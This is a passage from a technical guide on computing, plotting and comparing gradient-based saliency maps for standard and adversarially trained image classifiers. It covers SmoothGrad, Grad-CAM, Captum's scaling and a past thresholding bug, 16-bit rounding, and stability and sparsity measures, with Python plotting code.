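| Typical size in one noisy copy | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 63 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.0022 | 0.0003 | 7 |
| Squared variant | 0.0004 | 0.0000001 | 4,000 |
| VarGrad | 0.0004 | 0.00000001 | 40,000 |

In this example the gradients differ by a factor of 63, but the SmoothGrad maps differ by a factor of only 7, because the standard model's derivatives mostly cancel when averaged. The remainder is mainly sampling error, so averaging 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100 would reduce the ratio to about 3. If the code takes absolute values before averaging, nothing cancels and the ratio stays near 63.

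Squaring makes small derivatives much smaller. It turns 0.001 into 0.000001, and 0.0001 into 0.00000001, which rounds to zero in 16-bit arithmetic. It also exaggerates contrast within a map, since a pixel with a derivative 10 times larger gets a value 100 times larger. Taking the square root of the averaged squares brings the values back to the units of the gradient.

The noise level affects the size of a SmoothGrad map because the map is, in effect, the gradient of a blurred version of the output, and more noise means more blur. If the output is a probability, the ℓ2 norm of a map averaged over unlimited noisy copies cannot exceed about 0.4/σ for any model. This limit is about 4 for σ = 0.1, and doubling the noise halves it. The squared variant has no such limit because it squares the derivatives before averaging, so steep derivatives of opposite sign don't cancel.

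Noise can make a map larger than the plain gradient if the output is a log-probability, as in Zhang and Zhu's maps, because noise can lower the model's confidence. If the probability of the true class falls from 0.999 on the clean image to 0.9 on noisy copies, the factor 1 − pₜ in the gradient rises from 0.001 to 0.1. The gradients at the noisy copies could then be 100 times larger than at the clean image, and averaging them might not cancel all of the increase.

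The noise also has to be in the same units as the model's inputs. A standard deviation of 0.1 for pixels from 0 to 1 becomes about 0.44 after normalisation, so using 0.1 for both a model with built-in normalisation and one that expects normalised inputs would give them very different amounts of noise.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works at a late convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid of positions with many channels. If Aᵏ is the grid of values in channel k and Z is the number of positions, Grad-CAM computes one weight per channel and then a weighted sum:

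αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂f/∂Aᵏ (summed over all positions)

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

The ReLU removes negative values. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, which has 512 channels on a 7 by 7 grid. Each value in the map covers 32 by 32 pixels.

These derivatives never pass through the earlier layers, so small input gradients do not imply a small Grad-CAM map. In a ResNet, the map's size depends on the logit. After the last convolutional block, the network averages each channel over the grid and computes the logit as a weighted sum of these averages plus a constant. As a result, the map before Grad-CAM's ReLU adds up to the logit minus the constant. If that difference is 10, the average over the 49 positions is about 0.2, roughly 3,000 times the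 average of 0.00007 for integrated gradients. A robust model with smaller logits will have a somewhat fainter map, but the map will shrink far less than the input gradients do.

Most plotting code then rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. Margeloiu and colleagues did this, so their results show the maps' patterns but not their sizes. They trained the network to recognise three kinds of skin lesion, with several ℓ2 budgets, and judged the maps by eye. With a budget of 1.5, Grad-CAM highlighted only the lesion. At the other budgets, the robust models' maps also spread over the surrounding skin, and Margeloiu and colleagues considered them generally uninformative.

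They preferred budgets of about 3 to 5 for plain gradients and a budget of 4.5 for occlusion, which covers patches of the image and measures the drop in the predicted probability. A budget that gives clear gradient maps may therefore give poor Grad-CAM maps. This evidence is weak because it comes from a few example images from one small dataset, and maps also varied noticeably between networks that differed only in their random seed.

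### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the question, and only some methods allow sizes to be compared between models.

| Question | Method | Can sizes be compared between models? |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the output respond to a tiny change in a pixel? | Input gradient | Yes, with the same output and input units |
| How much does a pixel contribute to the score, relative to a baseline? | Integrated gradients | Yes, with the same output and baseline |
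| Which fine details matter, when the plain gradient is too noisy? | SmoothGrad | Only with the same variant, noise level and number of copies |
| Which part of the picture matters? | Grad-CAM | Not after rescaling, and before it only for the same layer and architecture |

Anyone who wants to show how much adversarial training shrinks the gradient should plot the plain gradient. Gradient times input also shows the shrinkage, but it hides the model's response to black pixels. SmoothGrad may be unnecessary for a robust model, whose plain gradients already tend to follow the outlines of objects. Zhang and Zhu drew the same conclusions from SmoothGrad and plain gradient maps. They chose these two methods partly because only Grad-CAM and variants of the plain gradient passed basic sanity checks by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018.

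Integrated gradients are the better choice for comparing contributions because they do not depend on input units, provided that the baseline is the same picture in both models. An all-zero baseline is black for pixels from 0 to 1 but an average grey for normalised inputs, so it can easily differ between two models by mistake. The baseline also has to suit the images, because a pixel that matches it gets an attribution of zero however important that pixel is. Margeloiu and colleagues avoided black for this reason, since melanomas are dark.

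Output scale still affects integrated gradients, since dividing all the logits by 100 divides every attribution by 100. Dividing each attribution by f(x) − f(x′) removes this effect and turns the attributions into shares that add up to 1. The shares still show cancellation. In the invented example, their absolute values add up to 100 for the standard model and 2 for the robust one. The shares become unstable when the output difference is close to zero, so such images are best left out.

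## Plotting very small attribution values

Attribution values of 0.000001 can give as clear a saliency map as values of 1 if the plotting software divides them by a suitable scale factor before assigning colours. Maps usually come out blank because the software skips this division, uses a fixed colour range, or converts the values to whole numbers before scaling them. Occasionally the cause is 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds very small values to zero, so no plotting method can recover them.

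### The Captum bug report

The plotting routine in Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, divides a map by a scale factor that is usually close to the map's largest value. In mid-2020, the routine skipped this division when the scale factor was below 10⁻⁵ and issued a warning that the attributions were probably all close to zero.

Andrei Margeloiu, the skin-lesion study's lead author, ran into this rule with his adversarially trained models. Lightrun's *Why not scale values when attribution values smaller than 1e-5?* reproduces his comment of 8 June 2020 from issue 393 on Captum's GitHub page. The models' plain gradients were around 10⁻³, well above the threshold, but their SmoothGrad values were only 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, and the map was essentially white. He did not name the SmoothGrad variant, but the squared one would explain values this small. The warning did not appear in his Jupyter notebook,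 so he spent hours tracing the problem to Captum's code.

The map was white because Captum uses a fixed colour scale, which by default runs from nearly white at 0 to dark blue at 1. The scale has 256 shades, so a value must reach about 0.004 to get the second-lightest shade. An unnormalized value of 10⁻⁵ is about 400 times too small.

A fixed threshold makes little sense for gradients because their size depends on the input units. A gradient of 10⁻³ with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 becomes about 4 × 10⁻⁶ with pixels scaled from 0 to 255. For the same network and photograph, the old routine would have drawn a clear map in the first case and a blank one in the second.

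Margeloiu suggested either adding a parameter to bypass the check or removing the check. Captum's developers changed the behaviour in version 0.3.0, released around November 2020. The release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, cite issue 393 and describe a fix that makes the image functions normalise even when the threshold is close to zero. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* lists version 0.9.0 as the latest, so only very old installations should still have the problem. Multiplying all the attributions by a million before plotting avoids the problem in those installations.

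### How Captum scales a map now

The current code of Captum turns attributions into a picture in five steps:

1. It adds up the red, green and blue attributions at each pixel, keeping their signs.
2. It selects a sign. The default is to take absolute values, but the user can also choose only the positive values, only the negative ones, or both.
3. It finds the scale factor. To do this, it sorts the absolute values from smallest to largest and adds them up one at a time until the running sum reaches 98% of the total. The last value added is the scale factor. The remaining 2% is the default allowance for outliers, and the user can change it.
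4. It divides every value by the scale factor and clips the results to between −1 and 1, so all outliers get the strongest colour.
5. It assigns colours over a fixed range, from −1 to 1 if the map shows both signs and from 0 to 1 otherwise.

For example, a map might have ten pixels with the values 8, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, all times 10⁻⁶. The table lists them in the order the routine adds them up.

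| Number of pixels | Attribution (× 10⁻⁶) | Running sum (× 10⁻⁶) | Value plotted, old rule | Value plotted, current rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.000001 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.000002 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 0.000004 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 0.000008 | 1 |

The total is 20 × 10⁻⁶, and 98% of it is 19.6 × 10⁻⁶. The running sum reaches that level only at the last pixel, so the scale factor is that pixel's value, 8 × 10⁻⁶. Because this is below 10⁻⁵, the old rule did not divide the values by it, and the map was blank. Under the current rule, the map uses the full range of colours.

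If every value is 50 times larger, the scale factor is 4 × 10⁻⁴ and the current rule draws exactly the same picture. The old rule would also have drawn this larger map correctly, so someone comparing the two maps in early 2020 would have seen a clear picture next to a blank one. Today they would see two identical pictures. Neither comparison shows that the values differ by a factor of 50.

Captum's colour bar shows the attribution values after they have been divided by a scale factor, so it always runs from 0 to 1 (or −1 to 1) and doesn't show their original size. The plotting function doesn't return the scale factor, so the user has to compute it separately.

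For the ten-pixel map, Captum's current code still warns that the results may be misleading, because the scale factor is below 10⁻⁵. This warning is usually harmless with a robust model and 32-bit arithmetic. Captum returns an empty map only when the scale factor is exactly zero, meaning no pixel has a non-zero value of the selected sign.

The scale factor also depends on which signs are plotted. Suppose the largest positive values in a map are about 8 × 10⁻⁶ and the largest negative ones about −1 × 10⁻⁶. Separate positive and negative maps each get their own scale factor and look equally strong. Plotting both signs in one map keeps them on the same scale.

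### What summing the channels loses

Captum sums the three colour channels before taking absolute values, so derivatives of opposite sign cancel. For a gradient, the signed sum is the rate at which the output changes when red, green and blue all increase by the same amount, so it measures the response to brightness and misses much of the response to colour.

Suppose a classifier separates ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, and its derivatives for the red, green and blue channels of one pixel are 5 × 10⁻⁶, −5 × 10⁻⁶ and 0. Making the pixel redder and less green raises the "ripe" score, but the pixel looks irrelevant if the derivatives are summed with their signs, because the sum is zero. The sum of their absolute values is 10 × 10⁻⁶. If three derivatives have the same size and random signs, the magnitude of the signed sum is on average half the sum of the absolute values. It also varies from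 pixel to pixel with the signs, which adds noise to the map.

For their skin-lesion maps, Margeloiu and colleagues summed the absolute values of the gradient across channels at each pixel, so the values in each map add up to the gradient's ℓ1 norm.

The signed sum is better for integrated gradients and gradient times input, because a pixel's contribution is the sum of its channels' contributions. For integrated gradients, summing absolute values would also violate completeness.

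Captum's plotting function also accepts a map with one value per pixel, so users can combine the channels themselves. If they pass in all three channels, these must be the last dimension of the array, whereas PyTorch normally puts them first. If the channels come first, the function adds up the pixels in each row of each channel and draws a strip 3 pixels high and 224 wide.

### Comparing the scaling rules

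Scaling rules differ mainly in how they treat a few very large values. In an invented map of 10,000 pixels, 9,000 background pixels have a value of 1, 980 pixels on the outline of an object have a value of 10, and 20 scattered pixels have a value of 100, again in units of 10⁻⁶. The table gives the value that gets the strongest colour under each rule and the resulting intensities, where 1 is the strongest colour.

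| Rule | Strongest colour at | Outline | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero to maximum | 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Minimum to maximum | 100 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 99th percentile of pixels | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Three standard deviations | 16.6 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Captum's 2% of total attribution | 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Logarithmic, from 1% of the maximum | 100 | 0.50 | 0 |

**Minimum-to-maximum scaling** stretches the values to fill the whole colour range. *Visualizing Results*, the guide to another attribution library, Zennit, describes it as that library's default. It can handle values of any size, but a single extreme pixel can make the rest of the map almost invisible. For absolute values, it is better to start the range at zero, as Zennit's guide also suggests, because otherwise the weakest pixel gets the colour for zero even if its attribution is not zero.

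If the values in a signed map run from −0.4 to 0.2, stretching them to between 0 and 1 moves zero to 0.67, so pixels with no attribution appear light grey. Dividing by the largest absolute value instead keeps zero in the middle of a range from −1 to 1.

The **99th percentile** rule sets the strongest colour at the value that 99% of the pixels do not exceed. Margeloiu and colleagues used it, following the SmoothGrad paper. In the example, it makes the outline fully visible because the 20 extreme pixels are only 0.2% of the map. However, it removes all differences among the top 1% of pixels. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 500 pixels, or a patch of 22 by 22. If a robust model relies on an area of this size, the map may show it as a uniform blob.

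The rule can also fail if fewer than 1% of the pixels have non-zero values, because the 99th percentile is then zero. SignXAI, another library, does not divide the map in this case, so a map with very small values would be blank. A 99th percentile of zero is unlikely for plain gradients, since even robust models have very few derivatives that are exactly zero, but it can happen after 16-bit rounding.

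Tsipras and colleagues clipped signed gradients at **three standard deviations** from the mean. The figures in the table assume that half of the values in each group are negative, so the mean is zero and the standard deviation is 5.5. The intensities are distances from zero, as a share of the largest distance. Here the rule works nearly as well as the 99th percentile, but it is more sensitive to extremes because the standard deviation depends on squared values. Changing a single background pixel from 1 to 10,000 raises the standard deviation to about 100 and reduces the outline's intensity from 0.60 to 0.03, while the 99th percentile stays at 10.

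Captum's cumulative rule treats up to 2% of the total attribution as outliers, not 2% of the pixels. The 20 extreme pixels in the example make up 9.6% of the total, so the rule does not treat all of them as outliers, and the scale factor is 100. Three extreme pixels would make up only 1.6%, and the scale factor would drop to 10. With four, it would be 100, so one pixel can change the intensity of the whole outline by a factor of ten.

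The *alibi.utils.visualization* module in Seldon's explanation library, Alibi, documents the same 2% rule. Its general heatmap function also offers a range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, which behaves much like the 99th percentile in this example.

**Logarithmic scale.** A logarithmic scale gives equal steps in colour to equal ratios between values, so it can show strong and weak pixels together. It needs a lower limit, because zero has no logarithm. If the limit is 1% of the maximum M, a value v gets the intensity

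1 + log₁₀(v/M)/2

and anything below the limit gets 0. Lowering the limit to 0.01% of the maximum changes the 2 in the formula to 4. The outline's intensity then rises to 0.75 and the background's from 0 to 0.50, which can make unimportant pixels look important. The limit should also be relative to the maximum, because a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁵ would bring back the old Captum problem.

For plain gradients, scaling to the 99th percentile is a reasonable default. It usually shows the most structure, and its main weakness is easy to check for by plotting the same map from zero to its maximum. A logarithmic scale helps find weak responses but is a poor choice for a main figure, since readers tend to assume that a pixel half as bright has half the value.

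### Display failures

In a display failure, such as the one caused by the old Captum rule, the attributions are correct and only the picture is wrong. Captum plots with Matplotlib, which by default avoids this problem for a map with one value per pixel. The colours then cover the full range of the data, as described in Seldon's documentation. Captum overrides this default with a fixed range, which works only if the division has taken place.

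Matplotlib treats an array with three colour channels as a finished colour image and ignores any range the user sets. It displays decimal values on a fixed scale from 0 to 1, so a gradient with values around 10⁻⁶ appears as a black square.

Converting to an 8-bit image, which stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, causes a similar problem. A common conversion multiplies by 255 and drops the decimals, so a value of 10⁻⁶ becomes 0.000255 and then 0. Every value below 1/255, or about 0.004, also becomes 0.

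*GuidedGradCam on EfficientNet*, a 2021 PyTorch forum discussion, shows how misleading this can be. A user had trained a network on skin images and got a nearly meaningless picture from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation. The user suspected the activation function, replaced it with ReLU and retrained, but the picture hardly changed.

The main fault was in the conversion to an image. Another participant in *GuidedGradCam on EfficientNet* worked out that the plotting code passed the raw attributions to a function that multiplies by 255 and converts to 8 bits. The values ran from −0.388 to 0.268, so they were not especially small, but an 8-bit image cannot store negative numbers, and most of the values were probably close to zero. Rescaling the values to between 0 and 1 before the conversion solved the problem. The new picture was still not very informative,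 but it looked like a typical Guided Grad-CAM map.

Captum also drops decimals when it prepares 8-bit images, for example when it uses the attributions to set each pixel's transparency. This is harmless now because the conversion comes after the division. Under the old rule, a map of very small values would have made every pixel fully transparent.

### Numerical failures

In a numerical failure, the attributions themselves are wrong. A value of 10⁻⁶ is not small enough to cause this in 32-bit floating point, the usual format in PyTorch, because this format keeps about seven significant digits for values down to about 10⁻³⁸.

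Margeloiu wanted to plot attributions for robust models despite possible floating-point errors, which should be small for values like his. Suppose SmoothGrad averages derivatives of about 10⁻³, each with a rounding error of one part in a million, and the derivatives mostly cancel to give an average of 10⁻⁶. The error in the average is then at most 10⁻⁹, or 0.1% of its value.

The standard 16-bit format is much less forgiving. It stores numbers below about 6 × 10⁻⁵ as multiples of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The ten-pixel map would survive this, with errors of about 1% or less. If the values were 50 times smaller, most of the map would be lost:

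| Number of pixels | True value | Stored in 16 bits | Correct intensity | Intensity from 16-bit values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six pixels are now zero, and two that had different values are now equal. Converting the array back to 32 bits does not recover the lost values. Some hardware also replaces everything below 6 × 10⁻⁵ with zero, which turns even the original ten-pixel map entirely to zero.

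Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers, so 10⁻⁶ does not underflow. But it has only two to three significant digits, which makes sums and differences unreliable.

Mixed precision, which speeds up a network by running parts of it in 16-bit arithmetic, can introduce these errors without the user noticing. Even if the final gradient is large enough to store, intermediate values may round to zero. If 32-bit arithmetic is too slow or needs too much memory, the user can multiply the output by a constant such as 1,024 before differentiating. This makes the gradient 1,024 times larger, and the user can divide it by 1,024 after converting it to 32 bits.

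Too large a constant causes overflow, because the standard 16-bit format turns numbers above about 65,500 into infinity. A single infinite attribution makes Captum's scale factor infinite, and dividing by it turns every finite value into zero. The map is then blank, but the warning about small values does not appear. If an attribution is NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation), the routine stops with an error instead.

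Captum's scale factor also depends on a running sum over all pixels, which can be wrong in 16-bit precision even if each value is accurate. If 50,000 pixels have a value of 0.001, the correct sum is 50. But a 16-bit running sum stops at 4, because 16-bit floating-point numbers just above 4 are about 0.004 apart, so adding 0.001 to 4 rounds back to 4.

Some attribution methods produce zeros for other reasons. Captum's developers addressed two such cases in version 0.4.0, according to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms. KernelSHAP estimates importance by removing groups of features, and when there were many features, some of its weights became too small for the computer to represent. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs near one image. Its default penalty, which pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, often gave users attributions of 0, so the developers reduced it from 1.0 to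 0.01.

### A plotting procedure

The following steps prevent most of these failures and make it easy to identify the rest.

1. **Compute in 32-bit arithmetic.** Turn off mixed precision for the network's forward pass and the gradient calculation. If the result still looks doubtful, compute one map in 64-bit arithmetic and compare.
2. **Inspect the range before plotting.** Print the minimum, the maximum, the median absolute value and the number of exact zeros, and check for infinite values and NaN. If the maximum is 10⁻⁶ and there are few zeros, a blank picture is a display failure. If most of the values are exactly zero, look for a numerical failure or for one of the other causes of vanishing gradients, such as a saturated softmax.
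3. **Combine the channels deliberately.** For gradients, add up the absolute values or take the largest one. For contributions, add up the signed values.
4. **Rescale explicitly.** Choose a rule, compute the scale factor, divide by it and clip. Then set the colour range by hand, from 0 to 1 for absolute values or from −1 to 1 for signed ones. Convert to 8 bits only after this step.
5. **Print the scale factor beside the map.** Readers can then recover the original values. In the ten-pixel map, an intensity of 0.5 and a scale factor of 8 × 10⁻⁶ give 4 × 10⁻⁶. The caption should also name the scaling rule, the output that was differentiated and the input units.
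6. **Save the unscaled array.** An 8-bit image has only 256 levels, and clipping removes all differences among the largest values.

In Python, steps 3 to 5 take a few lines for the gradient of one image:

```python
# grad: 32-bit gradient with shape (3, height, width)
m = grad.detach().abs().sum(dim=0).cpu().numpy()
s = np.percentile(m, 99)
if s == 0:
    s = m.max()
plt.imshow(np.clip(m / s, 0, 1), cmap="gray", vmin=0, vmax=1)
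plt.title(f"Scale factor: {s:.1e}")
```

The code assumes step 2 found at least one non-zero value and no infinite or NaN values. It scales each map by its own factor, which suits a single model but hides any difference in the size of attribution values between two models.

The ten-pixel map, arranged in two rows of five, can also be used to test an unfamiliar plotting library by plotting it once with the original values and again with the values multiplied by 50. If the first picture is blank and the second is not, the library applies a fixed threshold. If both are blank, it probably uses a fixed colour range without dividing the values. If the two pictures are identical, the library rescales each map, and the caption has to give the scale factor.

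## Comparing saliency maps of standard and robust models

A robust model's saliency map has much smaller values than a standard model's, and the values form a different pattern. Plotting both maps on one scale shows the difference in size, and giving each map its own scale shows the difference in pattern. Many numerical measures mix the two. Measures that ignore size suggest that the robust model's cleaner pattern is real, but a clean map can still give the wrong idea of what the model relies on.

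### One scale or two

If the standard map sets a shared scale, the robust map is almost black, as in the three-pixel example at the start. If the robust map sets the scale, the standard map is overexposed. Suppose the maps have the same pattern but ℓ1 norms of 3,000 and 57, close to the means for the standard and robust ResNet-50. Every pixel in the standard map above 1.9% of that map's maximum then turns white.

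A shared logarithmic scale is a compromise. If it covers four powers of ten, gradients that are 53 times smaller lower the intensity of every pixel in the robust map by 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, so both patterns can stay visible.

| Display | Question it answers | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| One linear scale | Which model responds more strongly to a small change in a pixel? | The robust model's pattern |
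| Separate scales | Where does each model respond most strongly? | The difference in size |
| Separate scales, with the norm printed on each map | Where does each model respond, and how strongly overall? | A direct comparison of single pixels |
| One logarithmic scale | How do the two models compare at a given pixel? | Modest differences within a map |

Separate scales with printed norms are the best choice for most figures, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used this format. The norm should belong to the image in the figure, because the ratio between the models varies so much from image to image. This code draws the pair:

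```python
# grads: {"Standard": g1, "Robust": g2}, each with shape (3, height, width)
fig, axes = plt.subplots(1, 2)
for ax, (name, g) in zip(axes, grads.items()):
    m = g.detach().abs().sum(dim=0).cpu().numpy()
    s = np.percentile(m, 99)   # for one shared scale, compute s only once
    ax.imshow(np.clip(m / s, 0, 1), cmap="gray", vmin=0, vmax=1)
    ax.set_title(f"{name}, l1 norm {m.sum():.3g}")
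```

Both maps also need the same scaling rule, since mixing rules could create a difference between models that have none.

### Measures that ignore size

A scale-invariant measure doesn't change when you multiply every value in a map by the same positive constant. The table groups some common measures by whether they have this property.

| Measure | What it captures | Scale-invariant? |
|---|---|---|
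| Cosine similarity | The angle between two maps, treated as vectors | Yes |
| Rank correlation | Whether two maps put the pixels in the same order | Yes |
| Top-k overlap | The share of the k strongest pixels that two maps have in common | Yes |
| Gini index | How unevenly one map's values are distributed | Yes |
| Hoyer sparsity | How small one map's ℓ1 norm is relative to its ℓ2 norm | Yes |
| Count below a fixed threshold | The number of small values in one map | No |
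| Absolute distance | The norm of the difference between two maps | No |

Some of these measures need a baseline. For example, two unrelated maps of normally distributed noise have a cosine similarity near 0 if the values keep their signs, but about 0.64 if the maps show absolute values. A similarity of 0.6 between two absolute-value saliency maps may therefore mean very little.

Absolute distances cause the most trouble in measurements of stability, meaning how little a map changes when the image changes slightly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a measure that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018. The measure is the largest ratio of the change in the map to the change in the image, over all images within a small distance of the original. A later version averages the change in the map over the same images. Both use the absolute distance between maps.

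Suppose a little noise changes each model's map by 20% of its norm. The distance between the maps with and without noise is then 600 for the standard model, whose map has a norm of 3,000, and 11.4 for the robust model, whose map has a norm of 57. The robust model's score is 53 times better, although both maps are equally stable relative to their norms. Even if the noise changed the robust map by its entire norm, the distance would be 57, less than a tenth of the standard model's.

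Dividing the distance by the norm of the original map removes this advantage. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) similarly proposes relative stability measures, which use percentage changes because attribution methods produce values of very different sizes.

### Smaller and sparser are separate effects

For a map with d values, the Hoyer sparsity of the gradient g is

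(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

It is 0 if all the values have the same magnitude and 1 if only one value is not zero. The Gini index sorts the absolute values from smallest to largest, g₍₁₎ to g₍d₎, and computes

1 − 2 Σₖ (g₍ₖ₎/‖g‖₁) × (d − k + 0.5)/d

The values 1, 1, 1 and 7 have a Hoyer sparsity of 0.61 and a Gini index of 0.45. Dividing all four by 50 changes neither measure, because the constant cancels in each ratio. (*Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (2015) gives formal proofs.) But the number of values below a threshold of 0.5 rises from zero to four, so the map would seem sparser if sparsity were measured by counting them.

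*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tested common measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. Hoyer sparsity failed the criterion that repeating the list of values should not change the measure. Repeating the four values above lowers their Hoyer sparsity from 0.61 to 0.47, but the effect is negligible with the thousands of values in an image gradient.

In 2018, Chalasani and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how adversarial training affects attributions. Scaling all the attributions equally does not change this index, so the gains in concentration they found were not an effect of overall size. They expected adversarial training to produce much sparser attributions than ordinary training with an ℓ1 penalty at a similar accuracy.

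Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity in both ways. In their ResNets, the share of derivatives below a fixed threshold rose with the training budget, but the gradients were also shrinking, which could by itself explain the rise. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the budget, both for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so the pattern itself became more concentrated.

They give exact figures for two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units, which they trained to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was about 15/255.

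| Training | Hoyer sparsity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with or without weight decay | about 0.12 |
| Adversarial | 0.20 |
| The close relative of adversarial training that their theorem covers | 0.22 |

The increase is clear, but the maps are not very sparse. Random numbers from a normal distribution also have a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.20, and numbers spread evenly between zero and a maximum have a sparsity of about 0.13.

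The change in pattern also explains very little of the shrinkage. With 3,072 input values and a fixed ℓ2 norm, raising the Hoyer sparsity from 0.12 to 0.20 lowers the ℓ1 norm by only 9%. A 50- or 100-fold drop must therefore come almost entirely from the gradient's overall size. The ImageNet measurements fit this, since the ratio between the gradient norms of the standard and robust Swin-B was similar in ℓ1 and ℓ2.

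Lunk and colleagues also separated the two effects by changing the attack. When they trained ResNet-18 against ℓ2 attacks, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient changed with the budget, but Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same, falling slightly at larger budgets. Varying the weight decay in ordinary training barely changed Hoyer sparsity. So gradients can shrink without becoming sparser, and the extra sparsity seems specific to ℓ∞ attacks, for which the dual norm is ℓ1.

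Their artificial data with two input values show the difference. In one square region, both labels are equally likely, so the data do not determine where the decision boundary should go. After training against ℓ∞ attacks, parts of the boundary there ran parallel to the axes, so the gradient depended on only one of the two inputs. After training against ℓ2 attacks, the boundary was roughly diagonal and the gradient depended on both.

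### Stability on the input side and the output side

In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues reported that adversarial training made saliency maps sparser and more stable under noise, but less stable relative to changes in the model's output. They compared a standard version of each network with an adversarially trained version and a second adversarially trained version that also blurs an early layer's feature maps with a Gaussian filter. They used a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNette.

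Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 9.5% to 67.7% on Fashion-MNIST and from 4.8% to 54.3% on CIFAR-10, but only from 1.6% to 12.2% on ImageNette. The ImageNette results therefore come from a model that is barely robust.

Bhusal and colleagues tested the maps' stability to input changes by adding Gaussian noise that did not alter the prediction and comparing the maps before and after. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. The standard models' maps deteriorated fastest as the noise increased. Adversarial training slowed the deterioration on all three datasets, and the filter slowed it further.

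SSIM can depend on the scale of the maps' values. Its formula contains two small constants that prevent division by zero, usually chosen for images whose values fill a known range. If a program uses constants chosen for a range from 0 to 1 and the maps' values are around 0.0004, the constants outweigh the other terms and the similarity is close to 1 whatever the pattern. Rescaling the maps first avoids this, but Bhusal and colleagues do not say whether they did so.

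Their theoretical argument for stability has a similar weakness. It covers a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w·x), whose gradient is H′(w·x) times w. The gradient always points along w, so when the image changes, the map's magnitude can change but its pattern can't (unless the slope H′ changes sign or becomes zero). The argument limits the absolute change in the map, but it doesn't show whether a deep network's pattern is stable.

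For the output side, they used relative output stability (ROS), which comes from *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*:

ROS = max over x′ of ‖(a(x) − a(x′)) / a(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, c)

Here a(x) is the map for image x, z(x) is the list of logits and c is a small constant. The maximum is over nearby images x′ with the same predicted class, and the division by a(x) is elementwise. Despite the name, a higher ROS means a less stable map.

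| Dataset | Method | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette | Gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette | Integrated gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

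Adversarial training made ROS worse in every row, and the filter partly reversed this. The differences are small except on Fashion-MNIST. A second table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 with the filter, so differences of about 0.2 may not be meaningful.

The denominator of ROS may well contribute to this result. The numerator is scale-invariant because it divides each change by the original value, but the denominator is in units of logits. Suppose a perturbation causes the same relative change in both models' maps, with a norm of 2, but changes the standard model's logits by 1 and the robust model's by 0.25. The ROS is 2 for the standard model and 8 for the robust one. Robust models tend to have smaller logits, and adversarial training makes their outputs change less under small perturbations. ROS can therefore get worse because the output became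 more stable, even if the map is no less stable.

The numerator can also penalize sparse maps. A value that rises from 1 to 1.1 has a relative change of 0.1, while a value that rises from 0.001 to 0.003 has a relative change of 2. The smallest values can therefore dominate the result even though they are invisible in the picture, and a sparse map has more of them.

The size of these effects is unclear, partly because the published values may be logarithms. If all 150,528 derivatives for an ImageNette image changed by 20%, the numerator would be about 78, and a ROS of 2.74 would require the logits to change by about 28, which is a lot for a small perturbation that doesn't change the prediction. If the values are natural logarithms, the rise from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST means ROS grew about eightfold, and a smaller denominator could explain much of that increase.

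Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would resolve this. Another option is relative input stability, also from *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, which divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the image. If both models receive the same perturbations, output scale doesn't affect the comparison. Cosine similarity between the clean and noisy maps would also avoid the problem with tiny values.

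### The cleaner pattern is not an artefact of rescaling

Multiplying a saliency map by a positive constant cannot turn noise into the outline of a bird, because it doesn't change the ranking of the pixel values. Clipping can change the contrast, so it helps to also compare the maps using a measurement that doesn't depend on how they are plotted.

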